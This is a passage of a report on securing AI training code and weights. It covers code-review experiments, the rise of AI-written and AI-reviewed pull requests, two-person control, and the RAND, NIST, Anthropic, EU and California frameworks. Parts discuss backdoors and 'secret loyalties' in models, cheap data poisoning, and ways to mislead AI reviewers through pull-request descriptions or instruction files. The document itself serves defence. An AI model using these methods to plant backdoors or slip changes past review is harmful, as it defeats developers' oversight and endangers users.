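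### Experiments with planted flaws

The Linux and xz cases involve skilled deception, but controlled experiments show that reviewers also miss flaws that nobody has tried to hide. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java code that manages employees' holidays. The researchers did not mention security at first.

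Each participant reviewed code with one of two flaws. In one version, text from a user went straight into a database command, which allows an attack called SQL injection. In the other, the program accepted a number without checking its limits, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative value. After the first review, the researchers warned participants that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again.

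| Flaw | Participants | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked number | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 |

The paper's text gives 18% for the unchecked number, but its counts work out to 21%. Both flaws come from a failure to check input, and participants could see everything they needed in the diff. But developers learn SQL injection as a standard attack, whereas they had to work out for themselves what would happen if someone entered −5 for the number.

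Reviewers miss security problems partly because they don't think to look for them. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 people and asked what they look for during review. Only nine mentioned security, although 105 worked on software where it mattered. When prompted about security, 111 said they always considered it.

In a further experiment with 150 participants, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, told some reviewers to concentrate on security. This made them eight times more likely to find the planted vulnerabilities. A checklist brought no significant further gain, even when the researchers wrote it for the exact flaws in the code. The figure of eight may be a ratio of odds, which would overstate the increase in the detection rate. The 2021 paper reports that participants were "seven times more likely" to find SQL injection, but that figure compares odds,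 and the detection rates of 65% and 21% differ only about threefold. Even so, telling reviewers to concentrate on security takes a team almost no effort.

In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues asked reviewers to look for security problems in a web application with SQL injection flaws. Braz and colleagues describe the detection rate as relatively low, so asking reviewers to look for security problems does not guarantee that they will find them.

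These rates considerably change the earlier calculation for 200 people, each with a 0.5% yearly risk of an account takeover. If an intruder's change gets through whenever the reviewer misses the flaw, the yearly risk is

1 − (1 − 0.005 × 0.35)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30

for a flaw as familiar as SQL injection, and

1 − (1 − 0.005 × 0.79)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

for one like the unchecked number. Without any review it was 63%. The experiments may understate what a good team achieves, because the participants were volunteers who did not know the code and could not question its author. On the other hand, nobody had disguised the flaws.

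### Why a reward weight is harder to judge

A wrong reward weight is more like the unchecked number than like SQL injection. Setting `brevity_weight` to 2.0 instead of 0.2 matches no well-known attack and breaks no programming rule.

Reviewers of ordinary code can often run the changed program and see the result within minutes. The effect of changing a reward weight appears only after training, perhaps weeks later and mixed with the effects of other changes. This also makes it hard for reviewers to improve, because they may never learn that a poor weight they approved caused a problem.

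A team can make some of the consequences visible earlier by scoring a few fixed replies under the old and new settings. In this invented example for the brevity team, r is the learned reward, b is the brevity score, and the total is r + w · b. It leaves out the KL penalty:

| Reply | r | b | Total, w = 0.2 | Total, w = 2.0 | Total, w = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and concise | 1.0 | 0.4 | **1.08** | 1.80 | 0.92 |
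| Useful but rambling | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 1.20 | **0.98** |
| Curt and useless | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | **1.90** | −0.30 |

The bold figures show which reply each setting rewards most. A reviewer might accept 2.0 or −0.2 in a diff, but would probably question either value after seeing this table. The calculation takes seconds, so an automated check can add the table to every pull request that changes the reward.

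The table covers only replies that somebody thought to include. Reinforcement learning explores a far wider range, so the model may find a high-scoring kind of reply that is not in the table. Once the model is trained, reviewers therefore still need the behavioural results that were needed in the GPT-4o case.

### What happened when AI doubled the workload

Reviewers now also have to read much more code. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged. The figure is self-reported and does not measure how closely people read that code.

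The most detailed evidence on review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of another company, an unnamed, medium-sized software business. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests they merged, with the help of AI. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

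Developers began using AI tools at different times, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started. They then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. This controls for differences between people and for events that affected everyone. It cannot remove all bias, because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools.

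Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In their more cautious estimate, He and colleagues associate a 1.46-fold increase with AI use. The added pull requests were larger than earlier ones, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

Reviewers could not keep up. The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold. The company responded by moving much of the work to AI reviewers:

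| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Any AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, roughly ninefold. In both periods, about half of all pull requests received a human approval without any comment. Some of those reviewers surely read the code and found nothing to add, but the records cannot show how many.

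*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for most of the gap. The review rate fell below 30% for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once.

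### What flat revert rates can and cannot show

The software company's quality measures barely changed. The share of pull requests that engineers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

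This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If AI had filled the codebase with obvious faults, engineers would have had to undo far more of it. But reviewers decide what gets merged, so the merge rate can stay high either because the code is good or because reviewers have become lenient.

Reverts count only the faults that somebody noticed. The study by He and colleagues looked for follow-up fixes within 7 and 14 days, but the xz backdoor lasted 33 days after its first release, and the Linux flaw in Wu and Lu's example lasted five years. Even if the revert rate stays flat, the number of faults can grow with the volume of code. For example, at an invented revert rate of 2%, 100 pull requests would lead to two reverts and 310 to about six.

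The rates provide almost no information about deliberate attacks. Twenty malicious changes would be 0.01% of the 196,212 pull requests, far too few to affect an average. He and colleagues also warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

### Who the two people are

Suppose the brevity team's engineer asks an agent to shorten the model's answers. The agent edits the reward configuration, a second agent reviews the diff, and the platform merges it. Only one person took part in what looks like a two-person review, and she may not have read the change.

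SLSA, whose Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree, defines a trusted person as a human. Counting humans gives these results:

| Arrangement | Humans who agree |
|---|---|
| An engineer writes the change and a colleague approves it | Two |
| An engineer directs an agent and a colleague approves the result | Two |
| An engineer directs an agent and approves its pull request herself | One |
| An engineer directs an agent and a second agent approves | One |
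| An agent responds to an automatic error report and a second agent approves | None |

Even the second row is weaker than the first, because a rule that counts the author as one of the two people assumes she knows what her change does. When an agent writes the change, she knows what she asked for but may not know what the code does. A careful team would therefore require her to read the diff before sending it to a colleague.

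SLSA's exemption for trusted robots does not suit a coding agent, because one person gives the agent new instructions each time it starts work and largely determines what it does.

GitHub identifies a pull request's author by account. If an agent works on an engineer's laptop under her account, GitHub treats her as the author and she cannot approve the request, which is the right result. If the agent has its own account, GitHub's ordinary rule treats the agent as the author, so she could approve its work as if she were a second person. When GitHub launched its own agent, Copilot, in May 2025, it closed this gap by barring the developer who assigned a task from approving the resulting pull request. Copilot's reviews at that time were only comments and did not count as approvals. A team that connects a different agent has to set up equivalent rules itself. At the company that He and colleagues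 studied, some pull requests eventually went through AI review and automatic approval.

Signatures have a similar problem. In 2025 Copilot did not sign its commits, so they failed branch rules that required signatures. A team could exempt the agent from the rule, but it would then lose the protection for most of its new code. If the platform signs for the agent, the signature identifies the agent's service and not the engineer who instructed it, so the platform must also record her name. An agent on the engineer's laptop may be able to use her signing key. Her signature is then valid on code she has never seen, unless the key requires a touch for each commit and she reads the change before touching it.

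A useful measure of security is how many people an attacker would have to deceive or compromise. With one engineer and two agents, that number is one. This resembles LiteLLM's October release, where the platform accepted two stolen tokens as two people. If the reviewing agent reads its instructions from a file in the same pull request, whoever controls the engineer's account can also tell it what to ignore.

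### AI review as an added check

AI reviewers find many bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a test from 98 public projects, using 1,000 past pull requests that each contained a bug people later confirmed. They gave an agent the project as it stood at the time and checked whether the bug was among its five most serious findings. A panel of three models judged whether the findings matched the bug, and the researchers' labels on a sample agreed closely with the panel's.

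The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Five months earlier, the best result was 47.7%, with Opus 4.6. The best agent also found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after the merge. Those bugs had passed whatever review the projects used, so an AI reviewer would have caught some that the existing process missed. An AI reviewer can also read every change in full at any hour, including the third of pull requests at He and colleagues' company that no human reviewed.

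The 71.9% can't be fairly compared with the 21% of participants who spotted the unchecked number, and doesn't show that the agent should replace the human, because the bugs were different and the agents could explore the whole project. The test also measured only how many known bugs the agents found, not how many of their other comments were wrong.

Several of Yang and colleagues' results are reasons not to count an agent as the second person. The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from a large company's private code, where reviewers more often needed knowledge that was not in the diff. An AI developer's training code is probably more like that code than like a popular public project. Agents also did worse on large, mixed changes, and they sometimes relied on misleading descriptions or comments. An attacker can exploit this because she writes the description of her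 own pull request. All the bugs in the test came from ordinary development, and agents may catch deliberately hidden ones less often.

Adding more agents may not help much. If two agents each missed 28.1% of bugs, independently of each other, about 8% (0.281²) would escape both. In practice, using several agents improved results by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. Those agents may have divided the work instead of repeating it, but the small gain suggests they tend to miss the same things. When a model from the same family wrote the code, the author and the reviewer may share a misunderstanding.

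Supporters of automatic review reply that human approval is often a formality. They have a point, since half of the pull requests at He and colleagues' company were approved without comment. Some teams have gone further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction from the software company StrongDM that code "must not be reviewed by humans". A good agent may well review a change to a button's colour better than a tired colleague would.

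However, even a careless human approval has some value that an agent's approval lacks. An attacker with one stolen account needs a colleague to approve the change, and that colleague can become suspicious, ask a question or remember the request later. Human review also spreads knowledge of the code, so someone besides the author can explain it when something goes wrong.

AI review does not necessarily reduce reviewers' workload either. In the survey for *Level Up!*, developers reported that it improved quality and speed, but those who used it did not find it easier to keep up with the volume of reviews. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI comments led expert reviewers to find more minor issues, but did not increase the number of serious issues they found or save them time. A sensible arrangement is to run the AI review first, let the author fix what it finds, and ask the human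 reviewer to form a view before reading the AI's comments.

### Where to spend human attention

He et al. recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may go ahead without human approval. A machine learning team should require human approval for changes to training and tuning artefacts. These reviews need not take long. If ten engineers each produce 44 pull requests a month, and 5% of the 440 change rewards, data references, prompts or the launcher, the team has 22 to examine closely. At an hour each, that is about two hours per engineer a month.

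The saving disappears if agents mix important edits with routine ones. The median pull request at He and colleagues' company grew from 35 to 61 lines, and a changed weight is easy to miss in a long diff. At OpenAI in 2019, the reversed sign was introduced as part of a refactor. The team should therefore require a separate pull request for every reward change, and have the platform reject any pull request that combines a reward change with other work.

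## What NIST, RAND, the EU and AI developers ask for

So far the brevity team has made its own rules. Official bodies and AI companies have published rules and recommendations that partly overlap with the team's. The published ones differ in whether they protect a model against theft or tampering, whether they are mandatory, and whether an outsider could find out that a developer had not followed them.

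### RAND's five security levels

The US research organisation RAND set out five security levels for companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their time, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at such companies. RAND defined each level by the attackers that a system at that level could probably stop, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

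| Level | Attackers | MFA | Code and configuration | Consent of more than one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two factors, usually a password and a text message or app code | Access to the codebase only for relevant staff | None |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Hardware keys for sensitive actions | NIST's secure development framework, and a log that nobody can edit | None |
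| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | No change | Frequent comparison of security software with a trusted copy | Two people for every update to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups | No change | SLSA Level 3 for all software | At least 24 hours for colleagues to block a change to the code around the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No change | Software only from the developer itself or an extremely reliable source | Several people before data leaves an isolated network |

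At SL1, an attacker can still relay an engineer's one-time code through a fake login page. SL2 prevents this by requiring hardware keys. The engineer has to use her key for every sensitive action, or at least for any that comes more than a short period, such as 60 seconds, after she last used it. A copied session cookie or access token would then be of little use on its own. RAND treats any direct access to the weights as sensitive, along with any code that can access them and any code or configuration that affects the system's security.

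RAND's two-person rule begins at SL3, which, unlike SL2, is meant to stop dishonest employees. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass the rule, and warns that people could do so through a "force submit" feature, direct access to files outside the usual tools, or existing vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's October attacker and, allegedly, the ByteDance intern used similar methods.

The 24-hour wait at SL4 is meant to stop an attacker who controls several employees' devices from proposing and approving a change overnight. LiteLLM's attacker did something similar with stolen tokens, and a day's wait might have given staff time to notice the altered release workflow. The wait would also delay urgent fixes, and RAND asks for it only on the code people use to access the weights.

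The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It offers the levels as a guide for security teams and does not certify them or penalize them for falling short.

### What a barrier against theft lets through

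RAND's security levels cover only the theft, copying or imitation of model weights. RAND acknowledges that model integrity also matters, but leaves it to others. The brevity example therefore falls outside these levels.

At SL3, researchers lose direct access to the weights. In one of RAND's designs, they can still fine-tune the model through two functions but cannot easily copy it. The first function takes an input and returns the output of the model's final layer. The second takes gradients for that layer, which show how each output should change, and passes them backwards through the model.

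If the brevity team trained this way, its reward code would stay on the researchers' side of the barrier. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the gradient they send is

g = R′(x, y) × ∂ log π(y|x) / ∂z

where z is the output of the final layer and R′ is the reward with the brevity term. The brevity weight w affects only the number R′. A run with w = −0.2 sends gradients of exactly the same format as a run with w = 0.2, so the interface accepts both.

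Another design limits how much data can leave the server, for example to 400 kilobytes an hour. To copy a one-terabyte model, a thief who used the whole allowance would need

10¹² bytes ÷ (4 × 10⁵ bytes per hour) = 2.5 million hours

or about 285 years. RAND advises developers to assume that a compressed or partial copy might be enough for a thief, but even a tenth of the model would take 28 years. Tampering needs no such quantity of data, and it goes in the other direction. The same design lets authorised users upload code and data to the server, and the minus sign in −0.2 is a single byte.

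Some of the controls work against both threats. A hardware key protects the reward configuration as well as the weights from outsiders, if the team requires it for both. RAND also notes that developers could extend the comparison with a trusted copy to check the integrity of the whole system. The easiest improvement is to add reward definitions, data references and prompts to the list of sensitive code, so that the SL3 two-approval rule covers them.

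### NIST's guidance on model development

NIST, the US standards agency, addresses tampering in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). The guidance adapts the agency's general framework for secure software to AI and lists numbered tasks, each with a suggested priority.

The high-priority task PS.1.3 is to protect model weights and configuration parameters from unauthorised access and modification. Booth and colleagues recommend keeping both apart from the training data, monitoring their integrity continuously and giving each person as little access as possible. For the weights, they also recommend extra protection in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, hashes, digital signatures, multi-party authorization and environments cut off from other networks. A developer who chose encryption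 and hashes could reasonably claim to follow this task without requiring a second person's consent.

It is also unclear whether "configuration parameters" include a setting like `brevity_weight`. The introduction gives model weights as its example of configuration parameters, but PS.1.3 lists the two separately. A team that wants its reward settings protected can name them in its own policy. Task PS.1.1 extends secure code storage to reward models and training pipelines, and recommends storing reward models separately from the models they train.

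Under task PS.2.1, the developer should give customers hashes or signatures for a model and its components, and should sign changes to the model. Customers could then detect whether someone had replaced a file, as the tokens Lasso found made possible. The task does not cover signed commits inside the developer's own repository.

PW.7, on code review, is the weakest of these items for a reward change. Under PW.7.1, an organisation decides whether a person reads the code, a tool analyses it, or both. A tool alone would probably miss a brevity weight of 2.0. NIST is stricter about design, where PW.2.1 calls for a qualified person who took no part in the design to check it against the security requirements, alongside automated checks.

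Booth and colleagues' other recommendations match problems that have already come up. They ask developers to track the provenance of the libraries and pipelines used in training, retest a model whenever they retrain it, and evaluate AI-written code the same way as human-written code. Provenance tracking would have given ByteDance's team a record to compare with the allegedly altered copy of PyTorch. Booth and colleagues add nothing specific to AI on MFA, and they expect developers to use their guidance together with the general framework.

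The guidance excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems, so it doesn't seem to cover edits to a live chatbot's prompt, such as the one made to Grok's in May 2025.

Booth and colleagues concede that they cannot give the same assurance for weights as for source code. Developers can version source code, trace its history and rebuild it. The final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, and developers cannot fully track what happens to the data and the model along the way. Booth and colleagues therefore ask organisations to secure what they can and document the parts and artefacts that their secure practices do not cover. For the brevity team, that list would include exploratory notebooks, any trial run whose settings nobody approved, and datasets from outside suppliers. The list takes little time to write and shows reviewers where an approved commit gives them the least assurance.

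The guidance is voluntary for organisations outside government, and Booth and colleagues describe it as a starting point to adapt, not a checklist. A 2023 executive order commissioned it, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A customer can still make parts of the guidance binding by contract. Booth and colleagues suggest agreements that assign each task to the model's developer, the company building a product on the model, or the buyer, and that specify how each party will attest that it has done its tasks.

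### Anthropic's call for two-party control

About a year earlier, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) had called for more than either document. It recommended "two-party control" over all systems involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. This appears to include the reward code, the launcher and the system prompt as well as the weights.

The mechanism Anthropic described is narrower. Nobody has standing access to a critical production system. An engineer who needs to work on one asks a coworker for access, gives a business reason and is let in for a limited time. The coworker approves her access but does not necessarily see what she does with it. If the brevity team's engineer got an hour's access to repair the launcher, she could also use it to start a run with `--brevity_weight=2.0`. To catch this, the team also needs to require a second person's approval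 for each change.

| Control | What the second person approves | What one person can still do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Over access to weights | Reading or copying the weights | Change the reward code that shapes the next version |
| Over access to a system | Entry for a limited time and a stated reason | Make any change the system allows during that time |
| Over changes | The exact code, setting or prompt | Read or copy whatever their account can reach |

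The measures in one row of the table do not replace those in another. For example, reviewing every change protects the model's behaviour, but the weights can still be stolen if any researcher can download them.

Anthropic also wanted developers to adopt NIST's framework and SLSA, both of which do address changes. It argued that making and deploying a model is "almost identical" to building and deploying software. That looks too optimistic for the training stage, given what Booth and colleagues conceded a year later, because the same code can produce different weights. The comparison is a good one for the reward code and configuration that go into a run.

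At the time, Anthropic said it was still implementing two-party controls and gave no date for finishing. It believed that even young AI companies without large resources could adopt them, and proposed that governments first require the practices from companies that sell to them. It cited an earlier executive order on federal purchasing, which had led software companies to invest heavily in meeting NIST's framework to keep their contracts.

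### Company policies and the laws behind them

By the end of 2025, developers had moved towards rules that depend on what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared twelve companies' published policies. It found measures to secure model weights in all but the Korean company Naver's. METR says these measures are meant to prevent theft by increasingly sophisticated attackers.

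Anthropic's policy at that time, version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, required stronger security once a model reached certain capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological, chemical or similar weapons. The 2023 post, by contrast, called for two-party control over frontier models in general.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs robust safeguards before release and "appropriate security controls" during development. A model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could, without further measures, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. These levels cover misuse,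 machine learning research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Capability thresholds make sense against theft, because the danger of a stolen model depends on what a thief can do with it, but they fit tampering less well. Neither Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 nor GPT-4o's flattery required a model that could help build a weapon. The harm came from how many people used the models and how much they trusted them. A developer that reserves its strictest controls for its most capable models may therefore leave a less capable but widely used model with weaker protection against a bad edit. It could avoid this by adding a second trigger for those controls, such as the number of users a change will reach.

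In all twelve policies, the companies say they intend to set up internal or external oversight and may revise the policy later. A company can therefore relax its promises, although a public change is easier to criticise than a private one.

Two governments have begun to back such policies with law. The EU's AI Act is binding, and its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, which METR quotes, signatories define measurable tiers of systemic risk. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one that the model has not reached. They may also take account of the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do. That option is useful against tampering, because a reversed reward may change a model's behaviour while leaving its capabilities intact. However, a tier does not determine who must approve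 a change to the training code.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, which makes some of their own promises legally binding. For example, a developer that promised in its framework to have two people approve every change to a reward function could break the law by ignoring that promise. Companies may therefore prefer vague wording, such as a promise of "appropriate" controls, which would leave little to enforce.

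### The case that tampering gets too little attention

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that developers and governments have focused on other aims of information security when they should have focused on integrity (keeping data and systems free of unauthorised changes). Companies protect availability (keeping services running) because outages cost them money, and RAND's security levels cover confidentiality (keeping secrets). Banerjee and Aarne found no framework for the integrity of AI models that maps the threats, grades the defences and gives concrete guidance.

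They divide attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion ranges from a political bias, which testers can find by asking enough questions, to a backdoor that stays hidden until a trigger appears in the model's input. The worst case they foresee is a "secret loyalty", in which a model's behavior serves the attacker in many situations without any trigger. They believe current models are not capable of this but may soon be.

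The texts compared here mostly support their claim. RAND's 2024 security levels cover only theft. RAND researchers extended them in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), again focusing on secrecy. The paper describes five levels and 44 ways for outsiders to obtain the techniques behind better models. METR's summary of company policies also gives theft as the reason for protecting weights.

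NIST is the main exception. PS.1.3 covers modification as well as access, and Booth and colleagues added a practice, PW.3, on checking the integrity of training data. Anthropic is a partial exception, since in its 2023 post it gave theft and misuse as its reasons but also asked for controls over development and training. SLSA's source track also deals with unauthorised changes, though for software in general. As Banerjee and Aarne rightly point out, guidance on integrity still has no equivalent of RAND's levels to show a developer which measures should stop a dishonest engineer and which should stop a foreign intelligence service.

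A respectable argument for dealing with theft first is that a company can withdraw a tampered model but not stolen weights. RAND adds that weights combine the value of the data, computing and research behind a model in one file, which is easier to guard than the rest. Banerjee and Aarne respond with an imagined attack in 2028, in which a backdoored coding agent writes subtly flawed software for nine months before anyone notices. The company can replace the agent in a day, but its customers must then distrust everything the agent wrote. This reply is convincing for models that produce code or decisions which other systems keep using, but weaker for a chatbot whose bad answers people can recognise and ignore.

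### What Banerjee and Aarne would add

Several of their proposals apply the two-person principle to things that a code repository may not contain. They want multi-party authorization before a new model goes into production, with independent verification that it matches the authorized checkpoint. They also want a log of who approved the deployment, which tests were run and how the model should behave. Changes to datasets and to the filters that remove harmful data would need multi-party authorization too. They recommend signing checkpoints so that nobody can replace the real model with a poisoned one.

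A server can periodically hash the model it is running and compare the result with the approved hash. This does not work during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed hash to compare against. Banerjee and Aarne consider saving the full state at each step but expect storage to be a major obstacle. For example, a model with one terabyte of weights and 100,000 training steps would need 100,000 terabytes for the weights alone. A hash takes up only 32 bytes, so a signed hash for every step would fit in 3.2 megabytes. An auditor could use those hashes to detect that someone had replaced a checkpoint between two steps, but not to tell whether a step itself was legitimate. That would require reproducing the step exactly, which is often impossible.

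Their main worry is poisoned data, and here the three controls have a clear limit. They cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. At 1,150 tokens (pieces of words) each, that is about 287,000 tokens. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to publish a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. In a training set of 100 trillion tokens, this is

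287 million ÷ 100 trillion ≈ 0.0003%

The calculation assumes that the same small number would work on a much larger model, which nobody has shown. But the attacker needs no account, commit or approval, because the developer collects the text from public websites. Approving a hash of the dataset wouldn't help, because the poisoned text would already be in the dataset when the hash was made. The controls are more useful for the smaller, private datasets used in fine-tuning, because an attacker usually needs inside access to change them.

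Banerjee and Aarne also differ from RAND on senior managers. For copies of the full weights, RAND's SL3 requires several approvals, including one from a key executive such as the head of information security. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives can often override security controls, justify unusual access and influence the people who review it. The two positions are compatible if the executive is one approver among several and cannot suspend the approval requirement. RAND partly recognises the danger in SL4, which includes instructions for employees on how to report a senior official outside the company, for instance to the FBI.

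Secrecy can also make review harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take compartmentalisation as their central principle, meaning that few people know the whole of a valuable technique. Banerjee and Aarne want to divide knowledge of data filters in the same way, but admit that this may make the filters worse and concentrate power in the few people who understand them. A reviewer who is not allowed to know why a reward function works can hardly judge a change to it. A team that restricts such knowledge should therefore give all of it to at least two people who can review each other's work.

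Even Banerjee and Aarne give little attention to the kind of edit that reversed GPT-2's reward in 2019. They treat data poisoning as the primary route of attack. They find it plausible that attackers would plant bugs in training infrastructure to slow development, but they leave such attacks out of scope. They want developers to sign records that include settings such as the learning rate, but they propose no specific rule for who may change the reward code. The few lines that define the reward are among the artefacts on the brevity team's list that these texts protect least.

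### Coverage, force and outside checks

Outsiders can verify the signature on a released model, but to learn who approved a commit in a private repository they depend on an auditor or on signed records from the platform. RAND asks for tests by an accredited outside company at SL2 and above. At SL3 the testers also receive employee credentials and access to the system's design and code. They could then try to change a reward weight without a second person's approval and start a training run with it. If the attempt failed, that would be better evidence of two-person control than a policy requiring it.

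| Text | Main concern | Second person's consent | Who has to follow it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's levels | Theft of weights | From SL3, for updates to sensitive code | Nobody | The security itself, if the developer hires testers |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Theft and tampering during development | One example among several for weights | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Hashes and signatures on released models |
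| Anthropic's 2023 post | Theft and misuse | For access to all systems that develop, train, host or deploy models | Nobody; Anthropic stated that it was implementing it | Only the published statement |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies, late 2025 | Severe harm from highly capable models | Not part of the capability thresholds | The company, which can revise its policy | The published policy |
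| EU Code, Measure 4.1 | Systemic risk | Not part of this measure | Companies that sign the Code | Whether the risk tiers are measurable, if they can see them |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Only if the developer's framework promises it | Large frontier developers, by law | The published framework |
| Banerjee and Aarne's proposals | Tampering | For model releases, datasets and data filters | Nobody | Signed checkpoints, if the developer shares them |
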